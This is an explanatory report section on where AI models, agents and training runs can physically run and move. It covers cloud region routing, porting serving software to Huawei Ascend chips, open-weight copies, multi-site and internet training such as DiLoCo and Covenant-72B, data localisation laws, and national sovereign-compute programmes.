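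Microsoft offers similar choices on Azure, its cloud service. A customer can confine processing to one region, allow it anywhere in a larger "data zone", or let Microsoft use any Azure region. In all three cases, stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. In May 2026 the EU zone included regions in nine countries, among them Norway and Switzerland, which are not EU members. Newer wording from Microsoft, quoted by the Japanese site Timewell, adds an Asia-Pacific zone. Data laws require some customers to use the narrower options, but the global option gets new models first and has the highest initial usage limits. Microsoft also charges half price for large batches of requests that can wait about 24 hours, which presumably gives it time to find idle chips.

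Sending a request to the wrong servers can make the answer worse, even if they run the right model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August 2025, this affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same servers as the first one, so some users got bad answers repeatedly.

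### When a region fails

Automatic routing doesn't protect customers from every outage. Microsoft warns that if a customer's primary region fails, the failure affects all traffic that goes there first, even with global routing. The model may still be working in many other places, but the customer's requests can't reach it through their usual entry point. A customer who needs continuous service therefore has to set up a second entry point in another region beforehand.

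The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 tested such preparations. AWS told customers to restore their data from backups elsewhere and redirect traffic, and suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia-Pacific (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*). Customers with backups abroad could do this, but others permanently lost data in the Emirates and Bahrain (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

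A model that runs in many regions would survive such an attack better than its customers' data would. Every replica has the same weights, so if one data centre were lost, the operator could copy them from another. The operator would still lose computing capacity. The remaining regions would have to handle the extra requests, and if their chips were already busy, some users would wait longer or get no answer.

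### Changing the type of chip

A move is simplest if the new site has the same chips as the old one. Any chip with enough memory can store the weights, but the serving software contains many small programs, known as kernels, that engineers write for particular chips. Well-tuned software can run a model much faster on the same hardware. LMSYS (2026), which develops open serving software, raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from about 113 to 423 tokens per second by having a small model predict the next few words for the large one to check.

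Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. This gives it more capacity in more places, but each type of chip needs its own optimisations, and Anthropic has to test that the answers are equally good on all three. In August 2025 two errors on the TPUs got past this testing. One, a faulty setting, caused some users who wrote in English to receive Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply.

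The other error was harder to find. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely next word, because parts of the calculation used different levels of precision, and they added a workaround. When they later fixed the precision and removed the workaround, they exposed a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the changes between 2 and 12 September. Its engineers had years of experience with Claude and direct help from Google's TPU team, so an operator new to a chip should expect at least as much trouble.

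DeepSeek's move to Huawei's Ascend chips required more new software. According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, DeepSeek spent months adapting its software to Ascend and released its V4 model late as a result. Part of the difficulty was that DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit number format called FP8, which Huawei's 910C doesn't support directly, so the company had to convert them to another 8-bit format to run them on that chip. The newer Ascend 950 supports FP8.

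At the end of September 2026, DeepSeek published support for Huawei's Ascend chips in six of its software tools, including programs for multiplying matrices and exchanging data between chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, argue that neither company could have managed alone, because Huawei had no leading AI lab to prove that its chips could run the best models and DeepSeek could not buy enough computing power elsewhere. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

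By December the newer V4.1 Flash model was handling substantial traffic from paying customers on Ascend 950s. The median wait for the first word was 0.28 seconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. These are DeepSeek's own figures, and caching improved them because the chips had already processed most of the input text for earlier requests. Still, they show that a service can move to Ascend chips without its users noticing.

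The next operator can reuse much of this work. DeepSeek released its serving code, DeepInfer, under a licence that lets anyone use it, and the code runs on both Ascend and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Other models may be harder to move. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate program that replaces large parts of the original. It has only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips, and which ones it has depends on the version.

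Older chips can also remain useful. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) tests a model with 284 billion weights on one server with four AMD MI250s, which date from 2021. After engineers corrected errors in the output, the server produced 89 tokens per second for a single user and about 1,330 in total for 64 simultaneous users. That is enough for a small organisation, but not for a service like ChatGPT.

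An operator switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends would also need more of them. Cunningham estimates that replacing one of Nvidia's newest Blackwell GPUs takes three to five Ascends for inference and eight to ten for training. Inference often depends on how fast memory can supply data, where Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. Training depends more on raw arithmetic and on constant communication between chips. This need for communication also makes splitting a training run across sites a separate problem.

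Training on Chinese chips is nevertheless becoming more common. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks this is technically feasible, but Meituan has not disclosed how long the training took or how efficiently the chips worked. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes DeepSeek's plan to train its next model mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips.

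A government that cuts an operator off from one type of chip can therefore delay the operator and raise its costs, but it can't make an existing model unusable if the operator has good engineers and access to enough chips of another type.

### Moving an agent

An agent is much easier to move than a model. If the agent's notes and files take up 100 MB, they cross a 10-gigabit link in less than a tenth of a second. The new site needs the agent's tools and passwords for outside services, but an ordinary server without AI chips is enough.

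The KV cache usually stays behind, so if the agent also switches to another replica of the model, the chips there have to process the conversation again. This causes only a short delay. The AMD server described above processed about 10,000 input tokens per second in tests with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. At that rate, a 98,000-token request would take about ten seconds to process.

An agent that calls a hosted model depends on the company that hosts the model, wherever the agent's own files are. If its owner moved those files from Nairobi to Lisbon, the agent would still send its requests to the same company, which decides where the weights run. The agent stops working if the owner stops paying or the company closes the account. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 on the US government's orders, agents using those models lost access in every country at once.

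The owner can connect the agent to a different company's model, since most of the agent's notes are plain text that any capable model can use. The agent may then work less well, because instructions and tools that suit one model may not suit another. The new company is also based in some country and can also withdraw its service. A government that wants to stop such an agent can usually find that company much more easily than the server that holds the agent's files.

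### Copies of open-weight models

An owner who wants to avoid depending on a host can run an open-weight model. Moonshot has put Kimi K2.6 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under a licence that lets others download it and run it themselves if they have a suitable server. Discoverer's guide explains how to run it on the Bulgarian centre's own hardware, where neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could switch it off. Existing copies would keep working even if Moonshot deleted the original.

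New open-weight models can now spread as soon as they are released. AMD's instructions for running Kimi K3 were available the day the model was released, and LMSYS and Nvidia have also published instructions. Each new operator can therefore skip much of the engineering that would otherwise slow it down. A Chinese company's model can also run on American chips in a third country without any of the three governments having approved that copy.

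Nobody knows how many copies of a downloadable model exist. Download counts are a poor guide, because one person may download a file several times, or download it once and copy it to a hundred servers. A government could order websites on its territory to remove a model, but this would not affect copies people have already made.

Most of these copies are probably not running. Storing a 594 GB file is cheap, but using it to answer a question at a useful speed takes a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Renting eight H100s costs about $120,000 a year at the rate above, and even those would have slightly too little memory for Kimi K2.6, which needs about 640 GB before it has much room for conversations.

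## Can training be spread over several sites and countries?

Chips that train a model together must exchange data because they are all changing the same weights, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions in different countries without exchanging any. A company with enough fibre between its data centres can split training between them, and researchers have found ways to train models over ordinary internet links. But the largest models trained over the internet have used thousands of times less computation than a site like Colossus 2 could supply in a few months.

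### What the chips exchange

In each step of training, the chips divide up a batch of text. Each group of chips works through its part and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight, one number per weight, to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their gradients, update the weights and start the next step. If one part of the system is slow, the other chips sit idle until it finishes, as Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

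DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, shows how much data this involves. At 32 bits per number, its gradient takes up about 2.7 TB. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training V3 took about 235,000 steps. If two sites had shared the work, each would have had to send and receive a full gradient at every step:

| Link speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
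|---|---|---|
| 60 megabits per second (a typical home upload speed) | 8 days | over 5,000 years |
| 10 gigabits per second | 72 minutes | 32 years |
| 1 terabit per second | 43 seconds | 117 days |
| 100 terabits per second | 0.4 seconds | 28 hours |

Distance matters much less than bandwidth. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres through fibre and back, and these delays would add less than seven hours to the whole training run.

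Even that delay is too long for some of the traffic. In large models, chips also pass intermediate results to each other at every layer, many times within a single step. NVIDIA keeps this traffic inside one rack, where each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, about 18 times its bandwidth to the rest of the data centre. Companies that train across distant sites therefore usually put a complete copy of the model at each site, so only gradients have to travel between them.

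### Dedicated fibre between a company's own sites

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. In an NVIDIA test with a model of 340 billion weights, 3,072 GPUs split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart reached over 96% of single-site speed. This is good evidence that distance alone is no obstacle, although 3,072 GPUs would fill only about 6% of one building at Abilene.

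Microsoft wants to do the same on a far larger scale. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta because no single place offered enough land and power. The sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the United States in a year. Neither of Microsoft's two articles names a model trained across both sites, so they are better evidence of its plans than of its results. Google, Cisco and Marvell are also developing networks to link separate buildings or regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

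Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 American sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model would have 72 trillion weights, over 100 times as many as DeepSeek V3. Each step would take about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange gradients, which would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Sending the gradients in the remaining time requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. Even so, the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

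The calculation assumes that the chips inside each data centre can work together efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that moving data between chips would start to limit training at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, and the hypothetical run needs 5 × 10<sup>28</sup>. Much larger batches might avoid that limit. The run uses batches about 17 times larger than DeepSeek V3's, a size that Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller training runs.

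Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can find enough power for them. Spreading training over several sites adds network links that can fail, makes the software more complicated and requires separate permits for each site. A single campus can also run any future training method, including one that needs more communication between chips than today's methods do.

### Letting each site train alone

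The alternative to faster links is to use them less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo algorithm, short for "distributed low-communication", works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, such as 500. It updates its weights with AdamW, a standard training method.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, to find how far training has moved each one.
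4. The sites average these differences.
5. They use the average to update the starting weights. This update uses Nesterov momentum, a method that moves a weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction.
6. Every site loads the updated weights and begins the next round.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.46 and 0.42. The differences are 0.04 and 0.08, which average 0.06. Subtracting this average from 0.50 gives 0.44, the same as averaging the two new weights. If earlier rounds also lowered the weight, momentum can take it below 0.44. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

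*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. For a model like DeepSeek V3 trained over a 10-gigabit link, the same reduction would cut the total time spent exchanging data from 32 years to about 23 days.

While sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites experiments in which increasing the number of sites from one to eight had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continues, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

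Later versions of DiLoCo mostly reduce the time sites spend waiting. In Streaming DiLoCo, the sites exchange a small part of the model at a time and keep training while the data travels. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, lets each site train at its own speed. Each site sends parts of its model to a central program called the syncer, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others keep training, and it can rejoin later.

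Google tested this in a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With the chips divided among eight groups, the system spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can keep running on fewer chips when some fail. In experiments on real models of up to 9 billion weights, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports benchmark scores about the same as those from ordinary training. This result is more encouraging than the earlier estimate of a 1.5-fold loss, but the models were small by current standards.

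*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, using links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, is easier to spread out. Much of the work is inference, in which copies of the model attempt problems, and these copies can be slightly out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes (separately connected machines) for its INTELLECT-2 model, according to Epoch AI. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights.

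### The largest runs over the open internet

Several small companies have trained models on machines belonging to many different owners. The table shows the estimated computing used in each run, based on the standard approximation of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 14 nodes at once |
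| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | At least 70 in total, about 17 at a time |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 330 nodes in total |

In a press release, the company 0G Labs (2026) claims it trained a bigger model, with 107 billion weights, over 1-gigabit connections in July 2025. The company has promised to publish the weights of a retrained version, which would let others test it.

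Covenant-72B is the best documented of the large runs. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that each participant supplied at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs and trained the model separately for 20 minutes per round. The participant's machine then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. This reduced each update from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Because anyone could join, a validator program tested whether each update improved the model and rejected those that looked copied or carelessly made.

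Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a node would need over two minutes to send its update and about ten more to fetch 19 others. The limits may apply to each GPU, but if they apply to each node, the chips would have been computing only about 60% of the time.

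The finished model performed respectably for its size, scoring 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. However, LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and it did better on several other tests.

*Agora* (2026) describes a training run in which Pluralis instead divided the model's layers among the participants, most of whom had consumer GPUs too small to hold the whole model. Training took 40 days, with machines joining and leaving throughout.

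### How far behind the frontier?

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. AI companies rarely disclose how much computing their 2026 models took, but the size of their data centres gives an idea. At 30% of its theoretical speed, the Colossus 2 data centre could do Covenant-72B's training calculations in about nine minutes, and roughly 16,000 times as many in 100 days.

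Epoch AI found that the computing used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. But recent growth looks slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier, or roughly fivefold growth a year. At that rate the gap would not close.

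Finding enough chips is a bigger problem than connecting them. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, comparable to the number used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment. Those machines can't train AI models, but Epoch AI calculates that the same money would buy roughly a gigawatt AI site, enough for a frontier training run in 2025. Bitcoin grew that large because it pays its participants well, and no AI training network has yet shown that it can do the same. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

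### Training across borders

There is strong evidence that training can be spread over several sites in one country, but much less evidence that it can be spread across borders. Google's four regions were all in the United States, as are Microsoft's linked sites. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's participants by blockchain ID, so their count doesn't measure how many people or countries took part. One documented cross-border setup, far below frontier scale, joined Nvidia GPUs in Quebec to AMD GPUs in Atlanta, with the controlling software in Frankfurt. CNCF's *Breaking the single datacenter assumption* (2026) presents it as a demonstration that such a system can work.

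The network would probably not prevent a larger attempt. If bandwidth needs grow in proportion to model size, Google's method would need between 170 and 420 gigabits per second to train a model with a trillion weights, at most about 0.2% of the MAREA cable's capacity. A company with large data centres in the United States and Europe could therefore probably train one model across both.

Spreading a training run over several countries would weaken each government's control over it. If a company used eight equal sites in eight countries, a government that closed one would remove an eighth of the computing power, and the other seven could continue, each with a full copy of the weights. The company's home government could still order it to stop training at all eight sites.

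Unrelated owners have no common head office to receive such an order, but they may still depend on the same suppliers. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, and needed recent Nvidia chips. The American government could have disrupted the run through either company without finding any participant. The participants might have switched to another storage provider, but replacing the chips would have been much harder.

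*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large data centres have attracted regulators' attention because they are easy to detect and belong to few owners. Low-communication training could use smaller sites that attract less notice. Fifty ordinary-looking data centres with 20,000 H100e each would have about as much computing power as Abilene. They would be about half as useful for training, if Epoch AI's estimate of the loss from splitting training across sites is extended to 50 sites. Buying a million H100e of chips would still be much easier to notice than the buildings.

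Smaller models are already harder to control. A training run the size of Covenant-72B's needs fewer than 200 GPUs at a time, which could sit in ordinary server rooms in a dozen countries. A rule that relies on inspecting large data centres would miss such a run, and Covenant AI has published that model's weights for anyone to download.

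## Do data laws and national computing programmes keep AI inside borders?

Data laws often keep people's records inside a country but rarely keep AI models there. A hospital needs a legal basis to send even one patient's letter to another continent, while an AI company can usually copy its model's weights there without asking a data regulator. National computing programmes are putting AI chips in more countries, but most of the chips come from American companies, and much of the capacity governments have announced does not exist yet.

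### Storage, transfer and compelled access

Separate rules govern where a company must store data, when it may send data abroad and who can force it to hand data over, and a single company may face all three kinds. For example, the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) requires a Vietnamese shopping app with a million customers to store their personal information and account details in Vietnam. This is data localization, a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. The decree lets the company choose the form of storage and does not itself forbid a second copy in Singapore. Vietnam's personal data law sets the conditions for sending that copy abroad.

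The Vietnamese police can also demand information about the app's users. The company then has 24 hours to provide it, or three hours if there is an urgent threat to national security or someone's life. This duty falls on the company, so it would still apply if the information were stored in Singapore. Other governments have similar powers. The US CLOUD Act, for example, can oblige American companies to hand over data they store in Europe.

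The table compares the main rules on storage and transfer in five jurisdictions. India's take effect in May 2027.

| | Data covered | Main duty | Exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Personal data | No duty to store it in the EU, but sending it abroad requires an approved destination or safeguards such as standard contract clauses | Explicit consent and a few other specific situations | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
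| China | Personal information and "important data" | Operators of critical infrastructure and the largest data handlers must store it in China; exports may need a state security assessment | Most exports of non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people a year | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover |
| India | Digital personal data | Transfers are legal unless the government restricts them; designated companies must keep specified data in India | Much outsourced work on foreigners' data | Up to ₹1.5 billion for designated companies that breach their extra duties |
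| Russia | Personal data collected from Russian citizens | Companies must record and store it in Russian databases | Treaties and legal duties, court cases, public services, journalism and research | Fines of 1–6 million roubles, then 6–18 million |
| Vietnam | Personal and account data of users in Vietnam | Domestic companies must store it in Vietnam; foreign ones must do so if the minister orders it | Foreign companies that cooperate with the police | An order to store data locally and open an office within 12 months |

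Russia has the strictest storage rule of the five. According to the law firm Lidings, the old text of the law required companies to use Russian databases when they collect Russians' data, and the new text prohibits foreign databases for that step. Denuo, another law firm, thinks this change, in force since July 2025, may outlaw the common practice of keeping a database in Russia only to pass the data on abroad. EPAM Law (2025) says it is unclear how much a company must do in Russia before it may send copies elsewhere. The fines listed in Morgan Lewis' *Data Localization Laws* are small for a global company. Blocking is a bigger threat, and Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016.

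By contrast, Rule 15 of India's new data protection rules, reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15*, permits transfers abroad by default, subject to any conditions the government sets on making the data available to foreign states. But under Rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), companies that the government designates as "significant" will have to keep in India any personal data it specifies on a committee's advice, along with the records of how that data moves. Rediff's *India DPDP Rules* notes that older rules for particular industries also still apply, including one for payments data. In 2021 India's central bank stopped Mastercard from taking on new customers for not complying with the payments rule.

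Vietnam uses local data storage as a punishment for foreign companies. The requirement applies if people have used a company's service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to act on three written police requests within six months. A foreign AI company that acts on police requests promptly may never have to store data in Vietnam.

EU law does not generally require personal data to be stored in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does restrict transfers of personal data abroad, which can include letting people in another country view it remotely. In 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data.

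### What data laws leave out

A company can store data in a country without having AI chips there. If ten million people each exchanged 2,000 tokens a day with a chatbot, their conversations would come to about 30 terabytes of text a year, which would fit on a few large hard drives. The company could keep those drives in Hanoi and do all the computing in Texas, as long as it met the conditions for sending the text abroad. This is why OpenAI can offer business customers far more regions for storage than for inference.

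Model weights mostly fall outside data protection law, which covers information about identifiable people. The exception is a model that has memorised personal details from its training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is anonymous depends on how likely someone is to be able to extract such details from the weights or by questioning the model. If a hospital trained a model on patients' letters and the model could reproduce them, sending its weights abroad might count as a transfer of personal data. Cloud companies evidently don't treat general-purpose models this way, since they load the same weights in regions worldwide.

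China's category of "important data", which covers data that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked, might include some training data. But a government that wants to keep a finished model from foreigners usually needs a different law, such as the export control law that the United States applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

### One hospital letter, two routes

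Suppose a hospital in Ghent wants a model to summarise a patient's discharge letter of 3,000 tokens, or about 12 kilobytes. The hospital rents the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, which can keep requests within the EU or route them worldwide.

With the EU option, the letter goes to Amazon's Frankfurt region and then to an EU region with available chips, say Stockholm, and the summary comes back the same way. The letter has passed through three countries, but all of them apply the GDPR, so the hospital has not transferred any data abroad in the legal sense. The hospital still needs a contract governing what Amazon may do with the letter. Amazon would also have to keep support staff outside Europe from reading it, or the hospital could have the same problem as TikTok. Amazon is an American company, so the CLOUD Act still applies to it.

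With worldwide routing, the letter starts out the same way, but Frankfurt may forward it to Tokyo, Ohio or Mumbai. The law treats these destinations differently:

- **Tokyo.** The European Commission has decided that Japan protects personal data adequately, so the letter can go to a company there much as it could to one in Sweden.
- **Ohio.** A similar decision covers American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.
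- **Mumbai.** The EU has made no such decision for India. The transfer needs standard contract clauses, and someone has to assess whether Indian law would undermine them.

The GDPR has no exception for short stays, even though the letter might be on the foreign chips for only a few seconds. The hospital needs a legal basis in place before the letter leaves, when it doesn't yet know where the letter will go. It would have to keep checking that its paperwork covers every country on Amazon's growing worldwide list. Many hospitals would reasonably decide that the 10% discount isn't worth it.

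The model needed none of this paperwork. Amazon had already loaded the same weights in every region that might receive the letter.

### Europe's rules for a sovereign cloud

The hospital can keep its letter in Europe but still depends on an American company. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation, three non-EU companies control over 70% of Europe's cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission's concerns include foreign laws that compel companies to hand over data and decisions made abroad that could cut off a service. Its proposal would rate cloud services at four levels of sovereignty, and each member state would decide which levels its public services need.

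| Level | Main requirement | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | No non-EU state can shut the service down remotely | 20% |
| 3 | Owners and control in the EU, staff with EU citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | About 1% |

The first three shares are the Commission's expectations for government data, which Digital Magazin's German article *Cloud* takes from the news site netzpolitik.org. The last is the share of public services that would need level 4, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. An American company with data centres in the EU could in principle meet level 1, so about 70% of government data could stay with the companies that dominate the market today.

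Cloud companies already sell services they call sovereign. Amazon runs a separate European cloud in Brandenburg with staff who live in the EU. In France, a company controlled by the defence group Thales runs Google's cloud software. According to Mondaq, American companies with separate European structures might reach level 2 and possibly level 3 under the European Commission's proposal. At level 3, the Commission could also recognise providers from certain non-EU countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

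The proposal is not due to be adopted until late 2027, and the European Parliament must first settle its position and negotiate with the member states. On 11 November 2026, the two members leading Parliament's work on the act presented a draft report, which Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) describes. They warned of "sovereignty washing" and want accredited auditors to apply one standard across the EU. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* adds that they would make private companies in critical sectors assess which of their activities need level 2 or higher. The requirement would cover hospitals, since health is one of those sectors.

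The act would also speed up permits, with the aim of tripling the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations* puts the cost at around €200 billion, most of it privately funded. Digital Magazin points out that the draft does not restrict who may build the data centres, so American companies could own much of the new capacity.

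### Announced and operating capacity

Sovereign compute is computing capacity that a government funds or regulates to keep it under national control. Governments apply the idea loosely, as the four programmes below show.

| Programme | Money | Chips available | Chips planned | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, €20 billion private | None | At least 600,000 | Probably AMD, Nvidia or Qualcomm |
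| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years | About 38,000 GPUs to rent, late 2025 | Original target of 10,000 | Mostly Nvidia, also AMD and Intel |
| Stargate UAE | $30 billion for the first gigawatt | None in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data | About 250,000 H100e by December 2026 | Nvidia, with OpenAI as the user |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 100 million francs | 10,752 | – | Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise |

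Europe's programme has the widest gap between planned and installed computing power. The European Commission uses "gigafactory" to mean a very large AI data centre that companies build and run with public support. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000 each. If each chip provided about 2.5 H100e, like the Blackwell GPUs at Abilene, the seven sites together would have 1.5 million H100e, about as much as Colossus 2 had in November 2026.

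The gigafactories would still increase Europe's current AI computing capacity by three quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that the continent has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power, or 2 million H100e if the world total is about 40 million. Europe's largest public machines are much smaller than the planned gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the best existing "AI factory", a publicly funded AI computing centre. Given the gigafactories' planned sizes, this implies that the best AI factory has about 25,000 chips, close to the 24,000 in Germany's JUPITER supercomputer.

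According to Open Future, the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion of the €30 billion headline figure. Member states are supposed to match that amount, and further EU funding depends on the next long-term budget. The combined €2 billion would pay for about 74,000 H100e at the estimated capital cost per H100e of DayOne's site in Johor. The rest has to come from private investors and future budgets. Public bodies are to commit to buying computing time, which should make it easier for the operators to borrow.

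The timetable has also slipped. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* listed the official call "for February 2026 or later", and it came out on 30 July 2026. The deadline then moved from 12 November to 3 December for one part of the tender and to 4 February 2027 for the other, because some governments had not finished approving their budgets. Under the schedule in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the sites should start operating within 18 months of selection, so the first might open in the second half of 2028. Between February 2025 and December 2026, Colossus 2 grew from nothing to about the size planned for all seven gigafactories together.

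India has moved faster by renting GPUs. Private cloud companies own them, and the government subsidises the researchers and start-ups that use them. The 38,000 figure is therefore the number of GPUs on offer, and doesn't show how many are in use or how many India would have had without the programme. The Emirates, by contrast, have a huge site that mainly serves an American company.

Switzerland's programme is the smallest, but it has already produced a model. In 2025 researchers at two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They trained it on the Alps supercomputer with 15 trillion tokens of text. That works out at about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Leading American companies use far more to train their models.

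Europe 2031 lists announced projects in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil that add up to almost 24 gigawatts, but warns that such projects may be less likely to go ahead than those in the United States or Europe. Its database suggests that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI computing at the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, if most of the announced projects go ahead.

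### Is sovereign compute mostly symbolic?

*The Sovereignty Gap in Compute*, a paper from the think tank Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, argues that most of what companies sell as sovereign compute is not sovereign. It lists seven things that a buyer may or may not control, from the power supply to the laws that apply to the provider. Many services encrypt data well and give the customer the keys, but the provider must still obey its home country's courts and depends on foreign chips. The author found no major provider that clearly admits in its marketing that its home country's law applies even to a service cut off from the internet. The paper says full physical isolation would cost roughly five times as much as an ordinary shared sovereign service, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure.

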